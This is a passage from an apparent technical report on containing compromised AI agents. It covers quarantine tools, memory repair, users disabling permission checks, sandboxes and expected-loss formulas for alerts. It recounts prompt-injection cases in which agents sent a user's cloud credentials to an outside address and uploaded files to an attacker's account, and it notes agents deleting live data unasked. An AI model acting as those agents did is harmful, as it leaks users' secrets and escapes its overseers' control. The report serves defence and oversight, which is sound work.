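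The optimised cut had a clear advantage in one extreme case, a single workflow at the highest rate of spread. Tainted tasks took actions outside their plans and started up to 200 new tasks. Full quarantine kept 54% of the healthy work, while the optimised cut kept 100% in all ten runs. At a lower rate, the two responses kept about the same amount. In 1,860 pairs of simulated runs with spread, the optimised cut was clean slightly more often but kept slightly less work.

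Most of the measured benefit therefore comes from the record of which agents read what. Full quarantine is a sensible default for ordinary incidents because it needs no cost estimates and sent fewer than half as many control messages as the optimised cut. The optimised cut is worth the added complexity when the tainted agents do a lot of other valuable work and the operator can say exactly which of their effects need protection.

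The comparisons with earlier research also need caution, because Airlock didn't test the original systems. Its version of G-Safeguard cut the links of the agent named in the alert and left 12 of the 54 runs clean. The original examines the team again after every round and might also have caught agents that became compromised later. Airlock's version of GUARDIAN stopped the faulty agent's whole team and left 15 runs clean, whereas the real system removes one agent at a time. A measure based on the work of Xie and colleagues blocked only the faulty source and left 3 runs clean. Their actual system checks claims before passing them on, and in their own tests it kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. Airlock's results show that acting only at the source is too late once other agents have read the bad data, but they don't show how well the original systems would have detected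 it.

### What has to be true for it to work

Airlock's safety depends on several conditions that a real incident may not meet.

Airlock is designed for faulty agents that don't adapt to it. It covers prompt injections, out-of-date data and agents that exceed their task, but not an attacker who studies the controls and tries to defeat them. Such an attacker might trigger false alerts to shut down healthy agents, for example. The researchers didn't test Airlock against this kind of attack.

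The alert must also identify the right source, which real alerts often don't. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 88 failed runs to their origins and compared those origins with the steps an existing data set had labelled decisive. The two matched in only 40 runs. In 37 others, the traced origin was earlier, typically by three steps. A forward trace that starts three steps late can miss agents that read the earlier error.

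Airlock can trace backward from an alert that reports only a symptom, with mixed results. In 36 test runs, the true source was always second on its list of suspects, behind the symptom itself. When Airlock acted only on the first suspect, 27 runs were clean. The other nine failed, all in a workflow where the original error had also spread along other branches. An operator can start from several suspects at once, which catches more of the spread but quarantines more healthy work.

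Every outside action has to pass through Airlock's control programs. This worked in the physical application, where all 1,870 changes in the lamps' state matched a logged command and none of the 704 commands that Airlock held switched a lamp. But the record and the switches don't cover anything that bypasses those programs, such as a thief using an agent's key elsewhere.

The logs must also arrive quickly. The researchers ran a workflow of 63 agents on two computers divided into 16, 32 or 63 logical sites. The coordinator, a single program with one database, couldn't keep up. With 63 sites, logs arrived 52 to 91 seconds late. Only 1 of the 22 runs across the three sizes was clean. Airlock did fail cautiously, since it never reported that it had contained the error and never released a hold too early. But the prototype becomes overloaded beyond roughly ten agents on three machines, according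 to the paper, so an incident as large as the one at Hugging Face would have overwhelmed it.

Finally, the record shows which data an agent was exposed to, but not whether that data influenced what it did. In a trial with three coding agents, three writes based on an old document led Airlock to mark 11 of the 22 entries on a shared board as tainted. Airlock also kept recalculating while an agent read the bad document to repair it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a tool that tries to determine which data influenced an action. On the paper's own benchmark, about 92% of the influences the tool reported were real, and it found about 93% of all real ones. The tool works as an offline audit, so it could help an operator release healthy work after an incident, but it misses too many influences (about 7%) to be used for deciding what to leave running during one.

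### Repairing what agents remember

After the late alert in the smart-home service, no measure produced any correct answers. Airlock can stop a tainted assistant from switching the lamp, but it doesn't remove the bad schedule from the assistant's memory.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to do that. Its 150 cases concerned shopping, travel and customer support, and each started with a wrong answer caused by a known faulty memory. The paper's own method uses the record to trace everything that depended on the faulty memory. It keeps conclusions that have independent support, discards the rest, and repeats only the steps needed for a new answer.

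| Repair | Correct new answer | Healthy memories kept | Recovered cases that failed again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34% | 79% | 43% |
| Erase all memory | 41% | 0% | 20% |
| Trace and repair | 85% | 100% | 27% |

Deletion did poorly because the agent had already copied the error into later conclusions. Erasing everything also removed facts the agent needed. The traced repair did much better, but more than a quarter of the repaired cases failed when the researchers asked the same question again. Repeating nearly all the steps reduced the failure rate to 7% but took about four times as many model calls. The extra calls seem worthwhile for an agent that handles money. Either way, an operator should ask the original question again before putting a repaired agent back to work.

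Like Airlock's tracing, this method only works if the faulty memory is known and there is a complete record of its use. It also can't undo actions taken outside the system.

### The office assistant's colleagues

The office assistant's operator probably doesn't have Airlock. Zhan and colleagues examined seven agent frameworks and protocols and found that none had a control for tracking or acting on the agents that used a faulty output. An operator can still build a rough version of the record from the access logs of shared folders, calendars and memory stores.

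Suppose an alert at 10:10 identifies the false address in the briefing. The operator should block that version of the briefing at once, then look up which agents have read it since 10:00. The purchasing agent has read it, so the operator pauses that agent and cancels any orders it has scheduled. The reporting agent can continue, because it read only the earlier version. If the purchasing agent wrote a supplier list at 10:07, the operator also has to check which agents have read that list.

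The operator also has to decide what to shut off for colleagues' assistants that read the same calendar. The operator should at least hold outgoing messages and payments from any assistant whose log shows it opened the entry, even though none of them has raised an alert. If there is no reliable log, the operator can't tell which assistants are safe, so it is reasonable to hold messages and payments from every assistant with access to the calendar, and lift the hold on each one after checking its context and memory.

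## When do users switch the controls off?

All of these measures depend on people tolerating them. Suppose the office assistant's operator requires approval for every outgoing email, and one employee gets forty requests a day. The employee may soon start clicking "approve" without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. The control is still on, but nobody is checking the emails. The employee may also avoid the requests by changing a setting or moving the work to an assistant that doesn't require approval. A changed setting at least leaves a trace, whereas a careless approval looks the same in the log as a careful one.

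### Passwords and the limits of patience

Security researchers noticed both problems long before agents existed. For *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Adams and Sasse collected 139 questionnaires about passwords, about half of them from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction company. Many had found ways around rules that clashed with their work. When people had to change passwords often, some changed only the number at the end, and others wrote the password down. Teammates who had individual passwords shared them.

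Half of the questionnaire respondents said they wrote passwords down. The other half left the question blank, so the true share could be much higher. The finding that workarounds spread is more useful to an agent's operator. Employees who had to get round one rule lost respect for the others, and some came to see all password rules as pointless. But employees weren't careless by nature, since those at the construction company, where the threats were obvious, protected their own passwords very well.

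*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008), based on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies, proposes that employees weigh the burden of a rule against what they and the company gain from it, and will bear only so much. It compares this willingness to a financial budget that managers can spend well or badly. By this reasoning, a prompt about a harmless file leaves the user with less patience for a later prompt about a payment. The interviews can't show how many prompts it takes to exhaust someone's patience, and the number surely varies. The general point has more support. *Comply or die is dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) analyses interviews with 126 employees about why they broke security policies, and conflict with productive work stood out as a reason.

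Windows User Account Control is a closer equivalent to an agent's permission prompt. Since Vista, it has asked for confirmation before a program uses administrator rights. In a study of 45 people who used Vista or Windows 7, 69% didn't use the prompts or respond to them correctly. Fatigue may explain only part of this, since someone who doesn't understand a prompt will answer it badly even the first time.

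### Warnings that people heed

Browser warnings provide the best evidence that people don't click through everything. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analyzed more than 25 million warnings shown in May and June 2013 to Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share their data. Users continued to the site after 9 to 23% of malware and phishing warnings. When the browser warned that it couldn't verify a site's security certificate, which proves the site's identity, they continued 33% of the time in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

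Accuracy probably explains some of the difference between the types of warning. The malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, while certificate warnings often came from a badly configured server. Accuracy can't easily explain the difference between the two browsers, though. Firefox required three clicks to continue and by default remembered the exception. Chrome required one click and showed the warning again on every visit. A person who visited the same misconfigured site every day could therefore add one click-through to Firefox's total and dozens to Chrome's.

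Akhawe and Felt found that people paid less attention to browser warnings that appeared more often. They also found signs that technically skilled people ignored warnings more, using pre-release browser use as a proxy for skill. Most users of coding agents are developers, so they may also be more likely to ignore warnings.

Laboratory tests had made people look more careless than this. In a 2007 test that Akhawe and Felt describe, 53% of 57 participants clicked through a certificate warning on a bank's website, compared with 36% of those who were logging in with their own details. People take more risks when they have nothing to lose, and some recent evidence about agents comes from tests with nothing at stake.

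### How carefully do people read an agent's prompts?

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, compared with the 93% it reported in March. These figures don't prove that users are careless. If 97% of commands are harmless, someone who reads every prompt carefully will approve 97% of them.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, since they may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

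To test whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode's classifier did far better on the same commands. The testers, more than a thousand people, refused only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so their reviews added little protection for the attention they required.

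Real developers may do better than these testers, who weren't working on their own code and so resemble the people who logged in to a bank with invented passwords. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% may also exaggerate fatigue, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. And Anthropic was using the results to justify a new default for its own product. But even if developers were three times as attentive as these testers, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

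### How many people turn the checks off?

Anthropic also counted how often Claude Code's users avoid the prompts altogether. These are the most direct figures on users switching the controls off, but each has both an innocent and a worrying explanation.

| What Anthropic counted | Share | What the figure can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive sessions that start with permission checks bypassed | 25% | Whether the agent was in a disposable environment with nothing valuable in reach |
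| Users who have bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% | How often they did so, since one click is enough to count |
| Active command-line users who have written a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% | Whether the rule left them exposed, since a narrow rule can be sensible |

Many of the rules are broad. Anthropic reports 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that allow any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who have written a rule, so the combined share is either 48% of all users or about 24%. The share of users with any such rule was growing by roughly one percentage point a week.

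None of this explains why people changed their settings. Some may have been tired of false stops, where the control blocks something harmless. Permission prompts aren't really false stops, though, because they appear for every action and don't signal that anything is wrong. Others may have wanted to leave the agent running overnight, which is impossible if it has to wait for answers. The closest thing to a stated motive comes from one customer, the payroll company Gusto. Anthropic said in a product announcement that Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

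At least one user reports switching the controls off after a false stop. In *Cursor Puts itself in more restrictive Sandbox mode*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes asking the editor's agent to run GitHub's command-line program. The program worked once, then failed until the user told the agent to turn the sandbox off. Nobody had attacked anything, and the quickest fix was to remove the protection. One report can't establish how common this is.

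Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* analysed records of Claude Code use at companies and measured how much of each turn, or uninterrupted stretch of the agent's work, involved a person. A person was active for 30% of the time or less in 9% of the shorter turns and in 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns. But a turn in this data ends when a person types something, so a long turn has little human involvement almost by definition. The records also don't show whether permission checks were on, so they can't be used to test Anthropic's 25% figure.

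### From approving to watching

Users who turn off approvals may still oversee the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

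Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. In its view, beginners check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. The figures fit this interpretation, but they also fit other explanations, several of which Anthropic acknowledges. Claude Code asked for approval of everything by default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users eventually changing the settings. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Users who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, and they may have trusted it more from the beginning.

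An interruption also doesn't necessarily mean that a user caught a dangerous action. When a language model sorted the interruptions by cause, the largest group (32%) were those in which users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, users found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but most of the listed reasons concern getting the work done.

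Watching an agent prevents some kinds of harm but not others. A developer can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes rewriting the wrong file and restore the old version, but an employee has no time to stop an email that sends in a second. Watching also gets harder as agents improve. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that users will find it harder to notice an agent going off course as its commands become more ambitious, and that watching is unlikely to work well for someone running several agents at once.

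### What sandboxing does to the number of prompts

A sandbox lets an agent work freely within fixed limits and ask permission only to go beyond them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced a sandbox for Claude Code in October 2025. The operating system stops Claude Code's commands from changing files outside the current project. Network traffic goes through a separate program that allows only approved sites and asks the user about new ones. The limits also apply to any script or program that a command starts.

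Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland) reports a smaller effect at Cursor, where sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

These two figures measure different things. Anthropic counted prompts among its own staff, while Cursor counted stops among its users, who may have had different settings and done different work. Cursor gives no sample or study design, so people may tend to use the sandbox for tasks that would have caused fewer stops anyway. Neither company reports whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully or whether fewer people turned the checks off. Asking less often could plausibly have these effects, and they are the main usability reason to want a sandbox, but they remain an assumption.

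Sandboxes can also annoy people. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. On the platforms Cursor's sandbox supports, about a third of requests run inside it. The rest may come from people who switched it off or never switched it on.

### Asking less often, and about the right things

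The obvious remedy is to ask users only about actions that matter, such as those that can't be undone. The autonomy study found that only 0.8% of tool calls on Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to access its models, appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 calls would ask for approval about eight times. But the estimate relies on a language model's classification of each call, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where old versions are easy to restore. An office assistant that mostly sends email would ask far more often. Its operator could exempt messages to colleagues but still require approval for payments and for attachments sent to new addresses.

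Another option is to let software decide which actions to stop. Cursor has a classifier that reviews an agent's riskier actions, much as Claude Code's does. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption of the user. They also mention that some enterprise customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. The contrast is less dramatic than it sounds, because the 4% excludes actions that never reach the classifier because a sandbox or a list of safe commands already covers them, and the 40% comes from a few organisations that may have had unusually strict rules.

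Anthropic has some evidence on whether fewer stops lead to less harm. Its researchers took coding sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work, and the sample includes only flagged sessions. Even so, measuring harm is more useful than counting prompts, and the result goes against the intuition that asking a person is always the cautious option.

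### Explaining a block

Adams and Sasse argued that people are more likely to accept a block if they know why it happened. They wanted security departments to tell employees about real threats, but many departments revealed as little as possible. An explanation also prevents confusion like that of the analysts who mistook Defender's restrictions for an attack.

More explanation isn't always better, however. Chrome put the details of a certificate error in the main warning, while Firefox kept them in a section that users had to open, and Chrome's users ignored the warning twice as often. The extra clicks in Firefox may explain the difference, so the comparison doesn't show that the text was at fault, but it does give some reason to doubt that a paragraph of detail will make anyone stop and think. For the office assistant, "This sends 30 invoices to an address nobody here has written to" is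 probably enough.

Explanations help agents too. When Betts and colleagues tested Cursor's sandbox, agents kept retrying a blocked command without changing anything. The engineers then changed the error message to include the restriction responsible and, in certain cases, a recommendation to ask for more permission. Agents recovered much better, and their scores on Cursor's internal benchmark improved, though the engineers don't say by how much. Users don't have to deal with the false stops that agents resolve alone. But a misled agent can learn from the same message exactly which permission to ask for next, so the operator should leave out the recommendation when the block follows a security alert.

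### Exceptions that end, and something short of "off"

Some stops will be wrong, so people need a legitimate way to override them. Zed, another code editor, sandboxes its agent's terminal by default and lets the agent request extra permissions temporarily. The user sees which permissions the agent is requesting and why. The agent can't request some permissions, such as write access to the folder where Git, the version control program, keeps its settings, because it could plant code there that later runs outside the sandbox.

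When an agent asks for more access, it is safer to judge the request by the list of permissions than by the reason the agent gives. If an injected instruction has misled the agent, that reason may sound sensible and still be false.

Temporary exceptions expire even if the person who relaxed a setting forgets to restore it, but they can also repeat Chrome's mistake. If an exception expires every hour and the employee needs it all day, the same prompt keeps appearing until the employee stops reading it. Firefox's exceptions lasted indefinitely but covered only one certificate on one site, which suggests that scope matters more than duration. Letting the office assistant email the company's accountant for three months seems safer than turning off all email checks for an hour, because an attacker who gets in during that hour can email anything to anyone.

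An operator can also offer a reduced mode, so that frustrated users have an option between on and off. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, can open a folder in read-only mode, with full access, or with permission to change files but not delete them. A user tired of prompts about deleted files can pick the third mode, which removes only the agent's ability to delete.

The control also needs to fail in a way users can tolerate. Cowork originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's own. If the virtual machine didn't start, Cowork didn't work. Anthropic moved the part that talks to the user out of the virtual machine, but the code that the agent executes still runs inside it. The agent can now respond and help find the fault even when the virtual machine is down. This removes one reason to switch the control off, though it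 doesn't prove that reduced modes keep people from doing so.

### Settings only an administrator can change

The remedies so far leave the user in charge. The strongest argument for taking some settings out of the user's control is that an attacker can mislead the user as well as the agent. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested this by emailing a colleague a prompt to run in Claude Code. The colleague ran the prompt, which looked like a routine task but included a step to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. In 25 attempts with the prompt, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Asking the user for approval offers little protection here, because the user has just asked for the whole task. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment, such as blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach, would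 have stopped the attack.

Developers can usually read a command and judge its risk, but most office workers can't. Anthropic argues that where a typical user couldn't judge an exception, an administrator should set a limit that is always on and has no exceptions. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox can run a command without it, so a tired user can remove the protection for that command with one click. In Cowork's original design, no part of the system had the authority to grant such an exception.

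A fixed limit can be set in the wrong place. Cowork's list of approved sites included Anthropic's servers because it has to contact them to work. Someone outside the company found that a malicious file could give the agent a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account, and the agent would upload the user's other files there. The rules worked as designed, since the upload went to an approved site. Anthropic now checks that these requests carry the key belonging to that session. Users could have done nothing about this flaw, which is a drawback of relying on an administrator's judgement instead of theirs.

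### Do locked settings drive people to other tools?

Critics of locked settings object that employees who can't switch a control off will use tools it doesn't cover. If the approved assistant refuses to send a spreadsheet, an employee may paste it into a personal chatbot account, where the company has no controls and no log. In that case, a looser rule would have been safer for the company.

Research on people partly supports this. A project that combined 200 interviews and 2,129 survey responses from two large organisations found that employees create their own security arrangements when the official ones interfere too much with their productive work. The researcher called this shadow security. Some of these arrangements are well meant, since the employees still care about security, but the security team doesn't know about them. One person Adams and Sasse interviewed, however, used other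 people's passwords for certain transactions so that those people would get the blame. Microsoft warns that teams may similarly respond to a ban on agents by building them under generic identities.

This evidence shows that people avoid strict controls, but most of it predates agents and concerns passwords and office policies. It doesn't show how many employees would move to an unapproved agent, or how strict a setting has to be before they do. People might be more likely to get around agent controls than password rules, because an unapproved agent is often free and takes a minute to open, but they might be less likely to if the approved agent is the only one connected to their mail and files.

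The operator has some control over that connection. An administrator can stop employees from linking new apps to the payment service, whichever assistant they prefer, and this protects the invoices better than a locked setting inside one assistant. It won't stop anyone from copying text by hand. To discourage that, the operator needs an approved assistant good enough that people want to use it, which is a reason to lock very little. The locked restrictions could cover sending payment records to strangers and changing the logs. For most other actions, employees are less likely to turn to another tool if they can get a block lifted the same morning than if they have to fill out a form and wait a week. If use of the approved assistant drops sharply after a new restriction, the operator should ask people what they are using instead before counting the fall in alerts as a success.

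## How can the options be weighed against each other?

An operator usually has to choose a containment measure before knowing whether the alert is correct. The choice depends on how likely a compromise is, how much harm each measure would still allow, and how much work each would interrupt. The operator can only estimate these roughly, but even rough figures can show when a broad measure is worth the disruption and which estimates affect the choice most.

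### How often is an alert right?

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the tool results an agent reads is bad. A detector catches 90% of the bad results and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. Out of 100,000 results, it flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 90 of its 1,089 alerts, or about 8.3%, are correct.

If one result in 1,000 is bad, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of clean results, only about 8% of its alerts are real. Many people would expect a much higher figure because they overlook the base rate, which is how common bad results are before anyone looks at an alert. Clean results outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, so most alerts come from clean results even at a 1% error rate.

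Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this reasoning to computer networks. The example was a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every intrusion could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records. At that false-alarm rate, catching only 70% of intrusions would lower the share of real alarms from 66% to just 58%, so the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Axelsson also cited research on power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

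Tests of current detectors give similar results. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained two prompt-injection detectors that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure. But if one input in 1,000 were an injection, only 7.0% of one detector's alerts and 3.8% of the other's would be correct.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies detectors that examine the record of an agent's tool calls after each session. If attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, one fairly good detector would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. If they hijacked 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct. At the 2% rate, 11.7% of alerts were correct when all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% when they all resembled attacks.

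Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to how reliable an operator's own alerts will be. In the 11 earlier evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. The detectors they trained on one benchmark did no better than chance on another. Adding tools can also raise the false-positive rate. When they hid all the tool names from one detector, its rate rose from 19% to 66%. An operator should measure the false-positive rate on the company's own past work, and measure it again after adding tools.

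The base rate is harder to measure, and it depends on where the text comes from. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues confirmed injections on about 9,600 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or roughly 1 in 125,000 (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026). At that rate, the detector in the example would be right about once in 1,400 alerts. But an agent doesn't visit pages at random, and a finance team's inbox receives far more attacks than the average web page.

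Repeated checks make false alerts more likely. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a detector that splits a 2,000-word document into 402 overlapping pieces. With a 1% false-positive rate on each piece and independent errors, the paper calculates a 98% chance of at least one false alert in a clean document. Under the same assumptions, an agent that reads 20 clean results during a task would have an 18% chance of at least one false alert.

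### When a response costs more than the attack

Responding to an alert has a cost even when the alert is right. *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Lee, Fan and colleagues, 2002) proposes a simple rule for networks. The system responds only if the damage an attack could do is greater than the cost of responding, and otherwise just logs the attack.

The damage estimate was the importance of the target multiplied by the severity of the attack. An attack that makes a system unusable scored 150 against a firewall but 60 against a Unix workstation. A simple scan, in which an attacker looks for weaknesses, had a base damage score of 2 and a response cost of 5, so it didn't justify a response. A false alarm incurred the response cost plus a penalty for disrupting legitimate work.

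Lee and colleagues tested the rule on simulated traffic from a military network. Across six detection models, responding to every detected attack avoided 71 to 79% of the avoidable loss, while responding selectively avoided 88 to 96%. The comparison is biased towards the rule because the researchers used the same loss estimates to choose the responses and to score them. A more informative result is that the model with the fewest errors didn't have the lowest loss, since some errors cause much more loss than others.

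The rule compares damage with response cost as if every alert were true, which is a serious weakness when 11 out of 12 alerts are false.

### Planning several steps ahead

Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, instead have the defender keep updating the probability that an intrusion is under way. Every 30 seconds, the defender counts new alerts and login attempts, revises the probability, and decides whether to take the next of three steps:

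1. Revoke all user certificates, which recovers accounts the attacker has taken over.
2. Block traffic from addresses that the detector has flagged.
3. Block all outside traffic, which stops the attack and the service together.

The defender earns a reward for each period in which the service stays up and loses points while an intrusion continues. Hammar and Stadler prove that, if more alerts are stronger evidence of an intrusion, the defender does best by taking each step when the probability of an intrusion reaches that step's threshold. Under this policy, the thresholds never fall from one step to the next, so the defender should need at least as much evidence to shut down the service as to revoke certificates, an earlier step.

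Their program learned the thresholds from simulated attacks. On a replica of a company network, the learned policies stopped almost every intrusion and did much better than acting on every alert. In simulation, using a separate threshold for each of the three steps also did better than using a single threshold for all of them. The policies did worse against stealthier attackers, sometimes acting before an intrusion had begun.

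This supports gradual escalation, but the researchers fixed the order of the steps beforehand, so the program learned when to act but not which measure to choose. The attackers also followed a set script. A follow-up, *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023), lets the attacker adapt to the defender.

### A formula for one alert

For a single decision about an agent, an operator can compare the measures with this formula:

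expected loss = p × r × H + A

Here p is the chance that the environment is compromised, and H is the full harm if nobody contains the compromise. r is the share of that harm that could still happen after the measure takes effect, and A is the loss from the work the measure interrupts. Doing nothing has an r of 1 and an A of 0.

Suppose the office assistant's operator estimates the full harm at $10,000 and expects each measure to last one eight-hour working day. All the figures in this example are invented. The table shows the expected loss after one alert, when p is 8.3%.

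| Measure | Share of harm remaining (r) | Lost work (A) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | $0 | $826 |
| Block the action | 0.5 | $5 | $418 |
| Disable the tool | 0.3 | $40 | $288 |
| Cut off the integration | 0.1 | $300 | $383 |
| Halt the agent | 0.02 | $600 | $617 |

Disabling the tool is the cheapest option. Halting the assistant prevents about $231 more in expected harm than disabling the tool but costs $560 more in lost work, though it is still better than doing nothing.

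To find where the best choice changes, the operator sets the expected losses of two neighbouring measures equal. For blocking the action and disabling the tool, this gives:

5,000p + 5 = 3,000p + 40, so p = 35 / 2,000 = 1.75%

The same calculation gives a threshold of 13% for moving from shutting off the tool to shutting off the integration, and 37.5% for moving from there to a halt. Below 0.1%, the best option is to log the alert and do nothing else. The detector's alerts about average web pages would fall in that range.

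### What a second signal changes

Suppose a second signal appears that is ten times as likely when there is a compromise as when there isn't. After the first alert, the odds of a compromise were 90 to 999. The second signal multiplies them by ten, giving odds of 900 to 999, or a probability of about 47%.

At 47%, halting has the lowest expected loss, at $695, compared with $774 for cutting off the integration and $1,462 for disabling the tool. Two fairly weak pieces of evidence have changed the best choice from disabling one tool to halting the whole assistant.

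The calculation only works if the signals are independent. If two detectors read the same calendar entry, the same odd wording may set off both, and the second alert adds little. A record from a separate source is better evidence. For example, the operator might find that the assistant looked up the stranger's address in a system it had no reason to use.

### The risk that people turn the control off

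A false alarm can cost more than a day's work if it leads people to disable the control. To include this, the operator adds another term:

expected loss = p × r × H + A + (1 − p) × q × D

Here q is the chance that a false alarm leads someone to disable the control, and D is the harm from later attacks that the control would have stopped. The factor (1 − p) applies this harm only to false alarms, assuming that people will accept an interruption that turns out to be justified.

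Suppose D is $20,000. The table shows the results for a q that rises with how much the measure interrupts.

| Measure | Chance of disabling (q) | Expected loss at 8.3% | Expected loss at 47% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the action | 0% | $418 | $2,375 |
| Disable the tool | 0.2% | $325 | $1,483 |
| Cut off the integration | 1% | $566 | $879 |
| Halt the agent | 5% | $1,534 | $1,221 |

After one alert, disabling the tool is still the best option. After two, cutting off the integration is now better than halting, because a false halt would make people much less willing to keep the control. The switching points rise to about 3.7%, 19% and 69%, so an operator who ignores the risk of losing that willingness will choose broad measures too early.

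### How fragile is the answer?

The choice of the integration at 47% depends heavily on the guess that a false halt has a 5% chance of leading someone to disable the control, though other guesses matter just as much. If the chance is below about 1.75%, halting again has the lowest expected loss. Nobody has measured this chance for agents. Anthropic's figures show how many people bypass permission checks, but not how often a false halt makes them do it.

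| One change to the two-alert example | Best choice | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cut off the integration, $879 | Halt, $1,221 |
| A false halt leads to disabling 1% of the time | Halt, $800 | Cut off the integration, $879 |
| The full harm is $20,000 | Halt, $1,316 | Cut off the integration, $1,353 |
| The second signal is only twice as likely under compromise | Disable the tool, $532 | Cut off the integration, $622 |

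The answer after a single alert depends less on the exact value of p, because disabling the tool is the best choice anywhere between 3.7% and 19%. The range that Abbasi and colleagues found by changing only the harmless sessions, 3.9% to 11.7%, falls within those limits. But the answer does depend on how well disabling the tool works. If the assistant can send the invoices through the calendar instead, and more than about 41% of the harm remains, blocking the single action is better.

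Lee and colleagues warned that attempts to put a number on every cost usually give misleading results, and recommended comparing relative sizes instead. The formula is most useful for that kind of comparison. An operator can try a low and a high value for each guess, see which guesses change the decision, and spend time checking those. If two measures come out within a few dollars of each other, the difference is too small to decide between them, and the operator should pick the one that is easier to undo.

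### Harm that nobody can undo

The formula treats a 1% chance of losing $1 million as equal to a certain loss of $10,000, even though the larger loss may bankrupt a small company. An average also hides the difference between a deleted file that has a backup and a confidential document that has reached a stranger.

One remedy is to limit the risk before comparing average losses. If r is the chance that the harm still happens, the operator can require p × r to be below 1% for any irreversible harm. After one alert, disabling the tool leaves a 2.5% risk, and cutting off the integration leaves 0.8%. The operator should then cut off the integration, even though its average loss is higher.

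The choice also depends on how reliable recovery is. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (Kreidl, 2025) describes a system that is working normally, under attack or broken. At each step, the defender can wait, take a defensive measure or reset the system. If a breakdown would be catastrophic and a reset might not repair it, the best policy is to reset as soon as an attack begins. If a reset always works, waiting may be best, because constant defence can be worse than occasional failures.

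Kreidl's main analysis assumes that the defender knows immediately when an attack has started, and reviewers rejected the original 2010 paper as too simple. With alerts that are right 8.3% of the time, resetting at every sign of trouble would be very disruptive. The distinction is still useful for agents. An operator with tested backups of a customer database can wait for more evidence before halting an agent that edits it, but backups can't recall invoices that have already been sent.

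### Delay and harm already done

The formula also assumes that a measure works immediately. If a share d of the harm happens first, the loss becomes:

expected loss = p × (d + (1 − d) × r) × H + A

Broad measures are less worthwhile when some of the harm has already happened, because they can prevent less of it. If half the harm comes before any measure takes effect, and the operator leaves out the risk of disabling, the switching point between the integration and a halt doubles from 37.5% to 75%.

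The measures take different amounts of time to work. Software can hold an email in milliseconds, while the manual halt at OpenAI in September took about two and a half hours. A halt expected to remove 98% of the harm may remove very little if it takes effect after the payment. An operator should therefore start with whatever works in time, then take the broader measure if the evidence justifies it.

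### When the source is unknown

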